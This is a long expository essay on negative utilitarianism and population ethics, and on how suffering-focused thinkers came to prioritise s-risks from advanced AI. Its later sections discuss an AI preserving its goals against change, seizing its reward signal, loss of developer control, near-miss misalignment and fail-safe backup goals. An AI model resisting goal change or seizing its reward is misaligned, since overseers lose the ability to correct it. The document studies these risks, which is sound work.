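Negative utilitarians disagree about how much more suffering counts than happiness. On the strict view, only suffering counts. On the lexical view, happiness counts too, but only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. On the threshold view, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently severe suffering. On the weighted view, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness.

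The threshold view may be the most familiar of these outside philosophy. Sotala and Gloor find it in Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. They also find it in the common belief that no number of minor pains is as bad as torture, and they quote David Pearce, a British philosopher who thinks that no amount of fun could justify Auschwitz.

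The table compares three invented populations. A happy life scores +1, an unhappy life −1 and a life of torture −100. On the threshold view in the last column, no amount of happiness can outweigh torture, but otherwise the ordinary total applies.

| Population | Happy | Unhappy | Tortured | Total utilitarianism | Suffering counts tenfold | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 950 (third) | 500 (second) | Second |
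| B | 5,000 | 900 | 0 | 4,100 (second) | −4,000 (third) | First |
| C | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 9,900 (first) | 9,000 (first) | Third |

With a tenfold weight on suffering, B falls below zero, so an empty world would be better than B, even though more than five in six people in B are happy. C still ranks first because it has so much happiness and only one victim. Each further victim would subtract 1,000 points, which another 1,000 happy lives would offset. On the threshold view, C is worse than an empty world however many happy people it contains, because nothing can make up for even one victim. This matters a great deal for a future with trillions of inhabitants, at least one of whom will almost certainly suffer terribly. A strict negative utilitarian would rank A first, C second and B last, since they contain 50, 100 and 900 units of suffering, and would prefer an empty world to all three.

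Fricke considers a version that takes up Popper's remark about one man's pain and another man's pleasure. Each person's happiness can make up for their own suffering, but not for anyone else's. To apply it, we work out the balance of happiness and suffering in each life and add up only the negative balances. Headaches and disappointments are then no reason to wish that most people had never lived, because the rest of their lives compensates for them. Fricke still rejects the view as a basis for general agreement, because if one person's life is mostly torment, it requires us to sacrifice any number of happy lives, if necessary, to make that torment even slightly milder.

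Many people who call themselves suffering-focused don't need any of these theories. They can give happiness and suffering equal weight and believe that relieving suffering usually does more good for the same effort. Ord finds this perfectly reasonable and expects nearly all classical utilitarians to agree. But this is an empirical claim, and it could prove false in a future where creating happiness takes few resources.

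### People who do not exist yet

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Sotala and Gloor illustrate the idea with a choice between helping a million people who are now in pain and creating ten million new happy people. Those who share Narveson's intuition would help the million. They can still oppose human extinction because it would kill people who want to live, but they do not see an empty galaxy as a waste of the happy lives it might have held. Most of them think it is bad to create a miserable person, however, and philosophers call this combination of neutrality about creating happy people and opposition to creating miserable ones "the asymmetry".

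It is hard to build a consistent theory on which adding people is neutral. Suppose that adding a person with a fairly good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same person with a wonderful life does too. Then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good, even though the person is better off in one of them. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge the problem and cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably difficult to state any acceptable theory of this kind.

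The German philosopher Christoph Fehige avoids the contradiction by counting only frustrated desires, a position he calls antifrustrationism. Giving a person one more wish and fulfilling it does not improve anything, because a satisfied desire is no better than one that never arose. The aim is therefore to minimize the total intensity of frustrated desires. On this view, the wonderful life in the example is better than the fairly good one because it contains less frustration, but neither is better than no life at all.

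Fricke shows that an antifrustrationist has a better answer about killing than a strict negative utilitarian, because most people strongly want to go on living and killing them would frustrate that desire. Antifrustrationism also allows people to choose suffering for the sake of something they want more. But every child will have some unfulfilled wishes, so the view implies that, as far as the child's own interests go, it would always be better not to have the child. The parents' desire for a child may outweigh those interests, but Peter Singer, among others, regards this implication as a fatal weakness.

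Fricke's remedy is to count a frustrated desire as a moral evil only if the person acting could have fulfilled it. Parents do nothing wrong by having an ordinary child, because they cannot fulfil all of its wishes and it does not wish it had never been born. A child whose life is mostly torment would wish that, and the parents could easily have fulfilled the wish by not having the child. This result is close to what most people believe, and Fricke concludes that utilitarians should adopt such a view. But the view gives up much of what attracted Popper, since the strong desires of many people can once again outweigh the suffering of one.

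### Tranquilism

Gloor's theory ranks experiences on a scale that runs from perfection to increasingly bad states. Hedonists use a scale that runs from bad through neutral to good, so that more pleasure is always better. For Gloor, a moment is as good as it can be for someone if it contains no craving, by which he means a felt need to change something about the present experience. Pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but a person in calm meditation or absorbed in music is also free of them. Gloor takes this idea from Buddhism and from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who saw an untroubled soul as the goal of life.

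Gloor's evidence comes partly from pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report feeling pain but not being bothered by it. If we see no reason to relieve such pain, then the bad part of ordinary pain must be the craving for it to stop. Gloor also imagines someone half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning who learns that a minute's walk in the cold would bring the most intense pleasure of their life. The pleasure would last two hours and leave no memory. He thinks a person who is perfectly content to stay in bed makes no mistake. Many readers will agree, but perhaps because they think nobody has a duty to maximise their own pleasure, which is compatible with the pleasure being worth something.

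An obvious objection is that holding one's newborn child for the first time is surely better than feeling nothing in particular. Gloor answers that much of the value of such moments comes from what they mean for a person's goals, and that the same feeling would appeal to us much less if it were based on false memories. His theory covers only the value of experiences, and he allows that achieving one's goals may matter too. He also admits that a hedonist could accept most of his psychology and still hold that pleasure is valuable in itself. People's introspection may differ, and he thinks it possible, though by no means obvious, that those who are often carried along by joyful anticipation find the theory less convincing.

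It follows fairly directly that neither an unconscious person nor someone who was never born lacks anything. On this view, creating happy beings is never valuable for its own sake. Gloor accepts that an empty world is, in a sense, better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones. Anyone who accepts this has to answer Smart's objection.

### A painless end of the world

If only suffering counts, a person who could painlessly kill every sentient being ought to do it. Ord thinks a strict negative utilitarian would support even a violent end of the world, since the pain it caused would be small compared with all the everyday suffering it prevented. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem against his own theory in 1955, three years before Smart did.

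*The world destruction argument* (Simon Knutsson, 2019) gives the most detailed reply, arguing that total utilitarians have the same problem. Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that they cannot object to someone painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with equally happy people. Knutsson adds a case in which someone could kill the inhabitants of a paradise without any suffering and replace them with beings who are very slightly happier in total. A total utilitarian has to call this right, whereas a negative utilitarian sees nothing to gain from it. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the common objections to it have counterparts like this.

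Knutsson goes further and finds the utilitarian's killings worse. People generally object least to killing when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. These comparisons don't help him much, because the animal benefits from its death and the attacker is a threat, but if someone destroyed a world to prevent suffering, most of the people killed would be neither in agony nor dangerous.

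He also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which starve or die young. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. AI may be the most feasible way to wipe out humanity, but it might then spread into space and create far more beings that can suffer. Negative utilitarians also have tactical reasons to compromise with everyone else. These are good practical reasons for a negative utilitarian not to kill everyone, but the theory still implies that doing so would be right if the facts were different. Knutsson grants that this implication also survives a similar defence, that moral people should train themselves never to consider such acts.

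The parallel answers total utilitarians well, and most philosophers who press the objection are sympathetic to some theory of that kind. But someone who thinks it is wrong to kill innocent people, whatever the benefit, can reject both theories. Gloor can also answer the objection in another way, because he does not treat tranquilism as a complete morality. He can say that the goals of people who want to live, and the importance of cooperating with them, can override the judgement that an empty world would be better in terms of experience.

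### Ord's essay and the replies

Ord posted his essay on his website in February 2013, after learning that some of his friends in effective altruism were negative utilitarians. He wrote it to change their minds, and he argues against each version of the view separately.

Against the strict view, he imagines a utopia full of love and joy whose inhabitants are about to lose everything but muzak and potatoes, though they will not suffer. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. The lexical view does, because it allows happiness to break the tie. In a variation, one inhabitant will prick a thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose will more than make up for the pain. If reducing the whole world to muzak and potatoes would prevent the pinprick, the lexical view requires it, even though everyone would be worse off, including the person spared the pinprick.

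Tranquilists can reply that Ord assumes what he needs to prove. If the people in the second world have no cravings, then on Gloor's theory their experiences are as good as those in the utopia. Gloor argues in his paper that a hungry person who enjoys potatoes and is not thinking about pizza is missing nothing. Knutsson goes further, saying that he has never had an experience he would call positive and that his greatest successes mainly brought relief. These replies make the strict view consistent for readers who accept them. Ord says that letting happiness affect well-being only by breaking ties is a "crazy view" of what is good for a person.

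His argument against the weighted view is harder to answer. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, there must be units for measuring both, and the natural way to find them is to ask what people would accept for themselves. Someone who is just willing to put up with a certain headache to hear a certain concert treats the two as equal. Multiplying the headache by ten overrules that person's judgment. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. By their own standards they gain 5, but with a tenfold weight the world loses 40, so the weighted view implies that we ought to stop them. Fricke similarly argues that people could conceivably be wrong to think that happiness ever outweighs suffering, but that being wrong by a fixed factor would be a very odd mistake.

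In a reply to Ord, Knutsson (2016) says that traditional utilitarians have just as much trouble with units, because they too need to explain what makes an amount of happiness equal to an amount of suffering. He also disputes Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or running for a bus to get to the theatre. A healthy person may not suffer at all while running. Even if it hurts a little, the exercise prevents health problems, and catching the bus prevents the disappointment of missing the play, so every negative utilitarian can approve. This is a convincing reply to the everyday examples, but it doesn't address the case of 5 and 10 units, where Ord stipulates the amounts. A total utilitarian can also adopt people's own trade-offs as the measure, which a weighted negative utilitarian can't do.

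Ord also claimed that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson found several who had. J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist placed themselves in the negative utilitarian family. Thomas Metzinger, who later co-wrote EAF's discussion paper on AI, had proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" in 2003. Several people on Knutsson's list hold only weak or modified versions, so the list refutes Ord's claim but doesn't show that the strict view is popular. The debate continued in 2022, when Magnus Vinding published the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. He wrote that people often cite Ord's essay as a strong case against negative utilitarianism, and also accused Ord of misrepresenting Popper.

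### Where to put the threshold

Anyone who accepts that happiness can outweigh a pinprick but not torture has to explain how it compares with the pains in between. Ord imagines a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only a finite number of times worse than the next, agony is only a finite number of times worse than a pinprick. If there are a hundred steps and each pain is twice as bad as the next, for example, the agony is as bad as 2¹⁰⁰ pinpricks, or about 10³⁰. Some amount of happiness outweighs one pinprick, so 10³⁰ times as much should outweigh the agony, which leaves no threshold beyond which pain is too severe to be outweighed.

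Keeping this view means rejecting a step in the chain, and Ord sees three ways to do so. Two almost identical pains might differ infinitely in badness, one extra pinprick might make things infinitely worse, or there might be some small improvement that no added happiness could bring about. He finds all three very unintuitive, though less bad than the consequences of the strict view.

Knutsson answers that the boundary can be vague, just as some people are bald and others are not, though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. He also proposes a version with a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than a million units, it could outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but not of two million, and no step in Ord's series of pains would have to be infinite.

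The ceiling seems the better of these answers, but in a world already close to it, another billion happy people would add almost nothing, while each new victim would still count in full. Appealing to vagueness helps more with a problem about words than with one about decisions, since a doctor or a government still has to know whether a particular disease falls above the line. Probability makes this harder, because almost anything we do slightly changes somebody's chance of ending up in agony. If even a tiny chance of agony outweighs all happiness, then happiness will hardly ever affect a decision. If it does not, defenders of the threshold need to say how large the chance has to be, which is as hard as drawing the first line.

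### How ordinary people weigh happiness and suffering

Much of this debate depends on intuitions, and until recently these were nearly always philosophers' intuitions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on what other people think. Lucius Caviola and David Althaus both came from EAF, though when the paper was published Caviola was at Harvard and Althaus at CLR. Their co-authors were Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, and Geoffrey Goodwin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania.

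In the first experiment, the researchers divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group imagined that everyone experienced both states and said what share of the time would have to be happy, with an average answer of 75%.

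Torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case these answers fit total utilitarianism. A second experiment, with 356 participants, therefore used a scale from −100 to +100. Participants required 72% of people to be happy when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In a third experiment, the researchers told 278 participants that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people concerned would regard an hour of one plus an hour of the other as neutral overall. Participants who judged a population still required an average of 62% of people to be happy, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. Those who judged shares of time required 60% of the time to be happy.

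The third result bears on Ord's objection. These participants accepted that the people in the imagined world weighed the two experiences equally, and on average they still gave suffering more weight, which Ord finds absurd. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, as a total utilitarian would. The averages also give little support to the strict or threshold views. In the first experiment, the typical participant who judged a population accepted a world in which a quarter of the people live as if under torture.

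Participants did not share Narveson's intuition either. A group of 157 people rated the addition of one person to a world of a million neutral lives, on a scale where 4 meant no change. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, so participants saw the happy addition as about as good as the unhappy one was bad. The researchers had expected suffering to weigh more here too. They found the same symmetry with another 369 people, whether the world was initially empty or held ten billion people.

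The asymmetry returned when people compared whole civilisations. The researchers asked 789 people to choose between smaller and larger populations and told them to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. If the inhabitants were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The preference for one billion happy people over ten billion resembles a ceiling on the value of happiness, although several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments despite the instructions.

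The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that, in preliminary studies, the researchers asked participants at what ratio of happy to unhappy people they would push a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly 100 to one. The range from 1.6 to 100 is compatible with very different moral theories. People may demand a higher ratio when deciding whether to act than when judging an outcome, or the wording may have had other effects.

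Some answers are hard to defend. In one experiment, 482 participants compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the second population because its average was better, though it contained nearly twice as much suffering. But when asked in general terms, they said that adding unhappy people to raise an average is bad. People prompted to think carefully gave somewhat less weight to averages.

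A survey cannot settle whether suffering matters more than happiness, because a majority can be wrong about ethics, and Caviola and colleagues surveyed American online workers who had mostly never considered the subject. Their study can show that non-philosophers commonly give suffering some extra weight but do not commonly ignore happiness altogether. The researchers' own sympathies probably did not distort the results much, because they published their data, registered most of the experiments in advance, and reported that people see value in creating happy lives, a finding unfavourable to suffering-focused ethics. David Reinstein, summarising two outside evaluations of the study, called it a strong start that needs follow-up work.

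The researchers also suggest an evolutionary explanation for the asymmetry. An animal that fails to avoid a danger may die, while one that misses a pleasure usually gets another chance, so evolution may have made pain the more urgent signal. If so, people's tendency to weigh suffering more heavily is weaker evidence that they should. But evolution presumably shaped our fondness for pleasure too, so a total utilitarian who dismisses that tendency on these grounds would have to explain why our fondness for pleasure deserves more trust.

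## From reducing suffering to the risks of advanced AI

None of these moral views is about AI, and for years the Basel group acted on them mainly by raising money to fight poverty and campaigning for farm animals. Its members turned to superintelligence because of several mostly factual claims about where most preventable suffering will occur.

### From battery hens to digital minds

Anyone who objects to battery cages already accepts that suffering can matter even when the being is not human and cannot complain. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) mentions anti-speciesism alongside "anti-substratism", the view that it makes no moral difference whether a mind that can suffer runs on neurons or computer chips.

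The next claim is that most minds that will ever exist may live in the future. DiGiovanni estimates that people kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of those minds were miserable, there would be 10¹⁹ miserable minds, more than 100 million for every land animal killed for meat in a year.

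Many of these minds could be software, which is easy to copy. Philosophers disagree about whether software can suffer, but Daniel told his Boston audience that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle. He also pointed to brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. Researchers have drawn up a roadmap for it, with milestones and a list of what they still do not know.

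AI matters to the argument because it might give people alive today a lasting influence over a huge future. The effects of a campaign won in 2016, by contrast, may have vanished in a thousand years. Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests that an AI smarter than humans would plausibly be better than they are at preserving itself and its goals. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds. An AI that judges every proposed change by its current goals has a reason to keep those goals, and it can make exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni calls the possible result a "persistent state", one the world would not leave for a very long time, if ever. The first AI able to defeat its rivals might create such a state, so the people who shape its goals could affect everything that follows.

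This only concerns people working today if such an AI may arrive fairly soon. DiGiovanni cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2059. This part of the argument needs less defence now that the leading developers are racing to automate AI research.

The remaining claims are about what one more researcher or donor can add. Althaus and Gloor's article for the Center on Long-Term Risk explains why few people work on the worst outcomes. Thinking about vast suffering every day is demotivating and may lead to depression, whereas people who work to prevent extinction are also protecting themselves and their families. *The case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* finds that suffering still gets comparatively little attention from people working on rules for AI.

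The argument also holds only if rare, terrible futures contain most of the expected suffering. Suppose a typical future contains 10 units of suffering and one future in a hundred contains a million. The rare future then contributes 10,000 units to the average and the typical ones about 10, so preventing the rare one matters far more. If future suffering instead has many unrelated causes of similar size, an altruist would do better to work on those that exist now. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness, which has no single root cause to remove. He also thinks that future people may well end poverty and congenital disease without our help, because they will have the means and the wish to.

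The argument depends most on the claim about persistent states. Someone who rejected it could accept everything else and still conclude that the best way to help is to get hens out of cages, because that is known to work.

### How suffering on that scale could arise

Sotala and Gloor distinguish outcomes that a superintelligence could prevent from outcomes that it could cause. To prevent the first kind, it would probably have to become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. A world government could play the same role, but Sotala and Gloor don't expect one soon.

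Without a singleton, competition might produce a miserable world that nobody wanted. Bostrom imagines an economy in which most minds are uploaded copies of human brains that work constantly. If anxious copies were more productive than happy ones, employers who insisted on happy workers would go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

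Technology can also remove suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Ben West, who describes people as "not evil, just lazy". In his view, they keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they will stop when growing meat from cells is cheaper. But West admits that laziness can also increase suffering. In today's computer games, a player may kill thousands of simulated opponents. If future game characters can feel, and designers find it convenient to leave them that way, the victims could far outnumber the players.

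Some s-risks could occur without AI. DiGiovanni describes settlers who value untouched nature and so spread wildlife to other planets, repeating the hunger, disease and predation of Earth's history many times over. He uses Tobias Baumann's typology, which classes this as an incidental s-risk, a side effect of someone's plans. An agential s-risk is one that someone causes on purpose. Animals may also be suffering on planets that no one has visited, which would be a natural s-risk, one that arises without anyone's intervention.

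A superintelligence could cause an s-risk by being indifferent to suffering. It would need many subordinate programs to run its factories and spacecraft, and some of them might be able to suffer. Writers on s-risks call these "suffering subroutines". Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to guide it. An AI that gave suffering no weight would use it whenever it was even slightly useful.

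Such workers might have no pleasures to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones lead people to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers would have much more use for the negative emotions. This stretches a theory about human emotions a long way, and Sotala and Gloor present it only as a possibility.

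Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm to minds inside an AI's own computations. To learn about human psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens, and the simulated animals could suffer as real ones did.

Even an AI that counted suffering as bad might cause a great deal of it. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in colonising space means the loss of 10¹⁴ potential lives, or about nine billion billion a day. A utilitarian AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer if it would take a day longer to design ones that don't.

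Suffering could also arise by accident. Daniel worried that the first sentient artificial beings might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone they were in pain, so their makers could hurt huge numbers of them without noticing. A superintelligence might also learn most human values correctly but get one badly wrong. Sotala and Gloor mention doctors in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values from history could adopt a priority like that and enforce it forever.

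The last two routes involve intentional harm. AIs in conflict may create or threaten suffering to pressure an opponent that cares about it. Sadistic or vengeful people may also use AI to inflict suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor give the example of developers who grant every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules for what happens there, which would almost guarantee that some owners are cruel.

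### How probable s-risks are

Almost no one in this literature gives a numerical probability for s-risks. In 2017 Daniel thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni later wrote that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. These statements give very different impressions but are compatible, since Daniel was speaking of s-risks in general and DiGiovanni only of the worst ones.

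Daniel denied that his argument was a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should obey religious commands however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell would be so bad. He said that Pascal had no evidence for one kind of hell over any other, whereas worries about s-risks start from scientific theories and from technologies that researchers already take seriously. He also said that people judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, and so underestimate the probability of unprecedented events. This bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that s-risks are absurd, but it does not show how probable they are.

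Althaus and Gloor argue that many separate routes can add up to a substantial risk even if each is unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total risk of almost 10%. But the routes in this literature are far from independent, because suffering subroutines, conscious simulations and miserable uploads are all possible only if digital minds can suffer.

Few people want vast suffering, and many want the opposite. Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, considered civilisations that spend some of their resources on producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If both took the same amount of energy to produce, even a weak general preference for pleasure would lead to more happiness than suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a mostly miserable universe less likely, but point out that the same technology would make extortion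 more terrible.

Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if they count intense happiness and intense suffering equally. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and very good futures, so the median future is less likely to be positive. Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor think nobody has enough evidence for such an extreme ratio, especially since technology has so far made life much worse for farm animals.

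### A comparison with extinction

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of priority depends on moral weights. Suppose there is an 85% chance of a good future worth +100, a 14% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1% chance of an s-risk occurring, worth −100. One project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and divides that point between the other two futures in their existing ratio of 85 to 1. Another project eliminates the chance of an s-risk, raising the chance of extinction to 15%. The table shows each project's gain in expected value if suffering counts 1, 10 or 100 times as much as happiness.

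| Weight on suffering | One point less extinction | One point less s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.98 | +1 |
| 10 | +0.87 | +10 |
| 100 | −0.17 | +100 |

If suffering and happiness get equal weight, the two projects are almost equally good. If suffering gets ten times the weight, preventing the s-risk is more than eleven times better, though preventing extinction is still clearly worthwhile. Preventing extinction does more harm than good only if the weight exceeds 85. It can do harm because each extra chance of survival includes a small chance of something terrible, as in the lottery that Althaus and Gloor described. If there were a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the weight would have to exceed a million for preventing extinction to do more harm than good.

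The comparison assumes that a percentage point is equally hard to gain in both cases. This favours s-risk work, because the extinction project only has to cut its risk from 14% to 13%, while the s-risk project has to eliminate its risk. If the same effort instead cuts each risk by one fourteenth, the s-risk project gains only 0.07, 0.7 and 7 with equal, tenfold and hundredfold weights. Extinction work is then far ahead with equal weights and narrowly ahead with a tenfold weight, and s-risk work overtakes it at a weight of about 12.

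Critics can therefore accept that s-risks are as severe as claimed and still prioritize preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor reply that s-risks may be easier to reduce. They argue that creating a utopia requires a great many things to go right, while avoiding the worst outcomes requires much less precision. DiGiovanni finds this plausible but unclear. The comparison with utopia also doesn't apply to many critics, who only want humanity to survive.

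The idea of turning an s-risk into extinction is useful for calculation, but these writers do not recommend it as a policy. Sotala and Gloor suggest that people with different values should focus on projects that lower one of these risks without raising the other.

### Fail-safe measures

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes two ways engineers make a dangerous system more reliable. They can duplicate important parts, for example with a backup generator, or add a feature that limits the damage when something fails, such as a fire suppression system. Gloor's 2016 paper, whose central idea came from Tomasik, proposes the second approach for AI.

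Gloor argues that a reliable route to utopia requires the right group to build the first dominant AI, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory description of those values, and perhaps also get its decision theory (the rules by which it chooses) right. If developers fail at any of these, they may lose control. But a world without humans could still contain a little suffering or a great deal, and Gloor wanted researchers to work on reducing it. He calls a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering an AI causes when developers lose control of it.

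One such measure is a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety tests. Researchers would have to agree on the tests, make sure the switch happens at the right moment, and choose the backup goal carefully. Sotala and Gloor warn that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to force concessions.

Gloor also suggests "dummy goals" for early experiments. Researchers who do not expect a sudden leap to superintelligence could still test their systems on goals that are easy to program, interesting to study and fairly harmless if the leap happens anyway. This would take them little effort, but they would have to care about a danger they consider remote.

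A further proposal is to concentrate safety work on the type of AI whose failure would cause the most suffering. Gloor argued, counterintuitively, that this might be an AI with modest goals, because it could spare more resources for simulations. The standard example of a misaligned AI, one that turns everything into paperclips, would have few resources to spare because it would always try to make more. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip would have galaxies of resources left over, and might use them to run endless simulations of possible threats. An AI that has seized control of its own reward signal would be in a similar position. Gloor therefore thought that safety work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by collecting rewards, might be especially valuable. He admits in a footnote that an AI with such modest goals may also be easier to bargain with.

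These proposals fit an AI whose designers can write down its main goal and a backup goal. Developers of large language models instead train them on text and feedback, and cannot simply read off the goals that training has produced. They would have to train in the backup goal too, and to test it they would have to make the main goal fail. The general aim of limiting the damage does not depend on being able to write goals down explicitly.

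Gloor writes that FRI had overlooked this kind of work because it had focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. He came to think it was more useful to divide the field into parts and ask which helped.

### Near misses

Some AI safety work may do harm if it only partly succeeds. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would cause suffering only as a side effect. If designers almost succeeded in giving an AI human values, its goals would be closely concerned with conscious minds, and an error might lead it to make them miserable. Gloor calls these cases "near misses". He imagines an AI with the goal of filling the universe with human-like beings, but with a mistaken standard for which conditions are good for them.

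A minor version of this error has already happened. DiGiovanni describes an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, it learned to produce as many of them as possible. Developers will probably notice a complete reversal like this during testing, so errors that appear only once an AI has real power are more worrying.

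On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes that in some near-miss situations, people who promote their values more effectively can make the future worse by those values. He compares the effect of alignment research to a Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises with the tax rate and then falls. To use invented numbers, an indifferent AI might cause 10 units of suffering, a near miss 1,000 and a fully aligned AI none.

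| Alignment research | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Fully aligned AI | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Partly successful | 45% | 5% | 50% | 54.5 |
| Almost complete | 4.5% | 0.5% | 95% | 5.45 |

In the middle row, halfway through the research, the chance of a fully aligned AI has risen from zero to 50%, but expected suffering has more than quintupled. Most people would still prefer this to doing nothing, because it offers an even chance of a very good future. Someone who cares only about suffering would prefer doing nothing, unless they expected the research to continue to the last row. The result depends on how bad near misses are. If they caused 100 units of suffering instead of 1,000, expected suffering in the middle row would be 9.5 units, slightly less than if researchers did nothing.

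Sotala and Gloor discuss a precaution proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his early warnings about AI. If an AI contains a complete description of what humans value, a small change could make it minimise what they value instead of maximising it. Yudkowsky suggests never giving an AI the complete description. Even a reversed AI would then lack the information to identify the states people consider worse than death, though an AI limited in this way could not build a utopia either.

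### Whether work against extinction is enough

Some safety researchers feel they are already working on s-risks, and to some extent they are. Daniel agreed that parts of technical AI safety and AI policy reduce both dangers, and Sotala and Gloor listed general alignment research first among their recommendations. Most people do not want vast suffering, so an AI that shares their values should prevent it.

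DiGiovanni is more sceptical and thinks alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. People may care little about digital minds, as they now care little about hens, and an AI faithful to them would carry that indifference into space. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly warns that aligning AI with "our current, flawed societal values" could lock in our moral blind spots. DiGiovanni adds that alignment would let a malicious person control an AI completely, and that slightly better alignment might turn a harmless failure into a near miss.

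Others defend work to prevent extinction because it keeps options open. As long as humanity survives, our descendants can think about ethics for longer than we have and correct our mistakes, which may include neglecting suffering. The philosopher William MacAskill has made an argument of this kind. DiGiovanni answers that s-risks mostly arise in futures where people with ordinary human values have lost control, so nobody could correct the mistakes. Settlers who leave Earth before humanity has finished this reflection might also be too far apart to coordinate. His answer is strong for a takeover by a misaligned AI but weaker for a world like ours, where people cause suffering through neglect and sometimes change their minds.

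### Which machines can suffer

In July 2017, a month after Daniel's talk, Michael Edward Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, published *Against Functionalism*, a critique of FRI. Johnson (2017) praised FRI's people and goal but argued that its philosophy of mind made the goal unreachable. He based his account of that philosophy mainly on Tomasik's essays. As a functionalist, Tomasik believes that consciousness consists of what a brain does and could therefore exist in other materials. He also thinks that "conscious" is a vague word like "alive", and that because no hidden fact settles the borderline cases, it is partly up to us where to draw the line.

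Johnson replies that people who accept this have no way to resolve their disagreements. Tomasik believes that animals suffer extensively, while Yudkowsky, who holds a similar theory of mind, is confident that they do not. If functionalists cannot agree on whether a dog suffers, Johnson sees no hope that they will agree about an alien or a superintelligence's worker programs.

Daniel, who commented on a draft, answered that the word "table" is also vague and that this troubles nobody. Johnson replied that vague words work well in familiar settings but lose their meaning elsewhere, and FRI wanted to apply this one to simulated brains and video game characters. Johnson has a point, since few people would devote their careers to preventing something whose existence was a matter of definition.

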